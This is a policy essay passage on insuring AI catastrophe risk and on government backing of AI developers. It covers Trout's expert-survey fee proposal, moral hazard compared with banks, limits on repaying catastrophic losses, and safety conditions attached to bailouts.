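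Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* instead proposes that the government sell the insurance and charge a fee each time a developer trains a large model. If experts put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 1 in 1,000, the fair fee is $100 million. If better precautions cut the chance to 1 in 2,000, the fee falls to $50 million. The estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers. Respondents would be paid more when their answers were more common than other respondents had predicted, which in theory rewards honesty. The government would ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee. Rivals could still exaggerate one another's risks, so the scheme depends on many independent experts. Nobody has tried anything like it on this scale.

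### Where AI companies differ from banks

The evidence on banks comes from averages across thousands of institutions, which are a weak guide to what three or five particular companies will do. With so few AI developers, officials could examine each one closely, which thrift regulators never managed with almost 4,000 institutions. But they would find it much harder to close one of three suppliers of a vital technology than one of 4,000 lenders.

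The Open Markets Institute argues that technology companies differ from banks because their collapse would not spread through the financial system to a comparable degree. That is a reason to think they would not need a rescue. The institute still expects bailouts to encourage excessive risk-taking, so it accepts the comparison with banks on moral hazard.

AI founders may also care about more than profit. In a 2025 article, Trout suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of a major accident. Trout's reason is that they believe the race to build very powerful AI could decide humanity's future. If the fear of losing money hardly affects them, a guarantee against losing it may not either. This is a guess about two people, but it is a serious objection to any argument based on owners' profits.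 It is a weaker objection to the argument about debt, because founders with grand aims would probably use cheaper borrowing to build even more.

Some possible harm is too large for any fund to repay. If an accident could do 10,000 of harm and the company is worth 500, its owners can ignore 95 percent of the harm. American insurers have about $1.1 trillion of capital behind all their property and liability policies. If AI killed most of humanity, which many AI researchers take seriously, no government would be left to pay and few people would be left to compensate. Trout accepts that such a loss couldn't be repaid, and the proposed fee would then work as a tax on dangerous projects. Safety rules and criminal penalties, which Shavell also discusses, don't depend on a company's ability to pay. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) likewise presents insurance as a way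 to help regulators rather than replace them.

A disaster could also make a rescue less likely. After the Three Mile Island accident, the government cracked down on the nuclear industry, and a company that expects a crackdown can't count on much help. Trout also looked briefly at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and found that the government gave the companies responsible little help that they did not have to repay. The government therefore seems more likely to back a company after an ordinary business failure than after a catastrophe. In the testing example, backing after an ordinary business failure is the kind that made the owners more careful.

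### Whether backing could buy safety

Trout and colleagues think the government could cover the worst losses and in return require better security, more openness about risks, and premiums that pay for dealing with the disruption AI causes. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, which no private company could produce. The fees under the Price-Anderson Act have brought the government a modest profit, though it has not had to pay for a worst-case accident.

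The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, takes the opposite view in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026). It wants Democrats to reject public money for the industry in advance and under any circumstances. Trout doubts that a government can credibly promise not to rescue an industry that the economy depends on. If companies expect help anyway, they already have a guarantee that they don't pay for, and the government might do better to charge for it and attach conditions. But a formal guarantee would make a rescue more certain, so lenders would charge even less for risk.

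Leicht would have the government support AI development as a whole without taking on the risks of OpenAI's own business strategy. That would keep some pressure on each company, since help open to every developer doesn't save a particular one from its mistakes. The government would find it hard to keep to this policy if the largest company were in trouble.

The conditions attached to government backing also tend to weaken over time. Kansas dropped its capital requirement for insured banks during a boom, and Congress and the thrift regulators relaxed theirs during a crisis. Trout suggests giving an AI scheme an expiry date, but Congress also meant deposit insurance to be temporary, and it still exists.

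Since catastrophes are rare, a condition on government backing that applied only after one would come too late. The government could instead stop paying a company that skipped its safety tests or hid the results, since inspectors can check for both every year. Managers would take that threat seriously only if the agencies using the company's models could do without them for a while.
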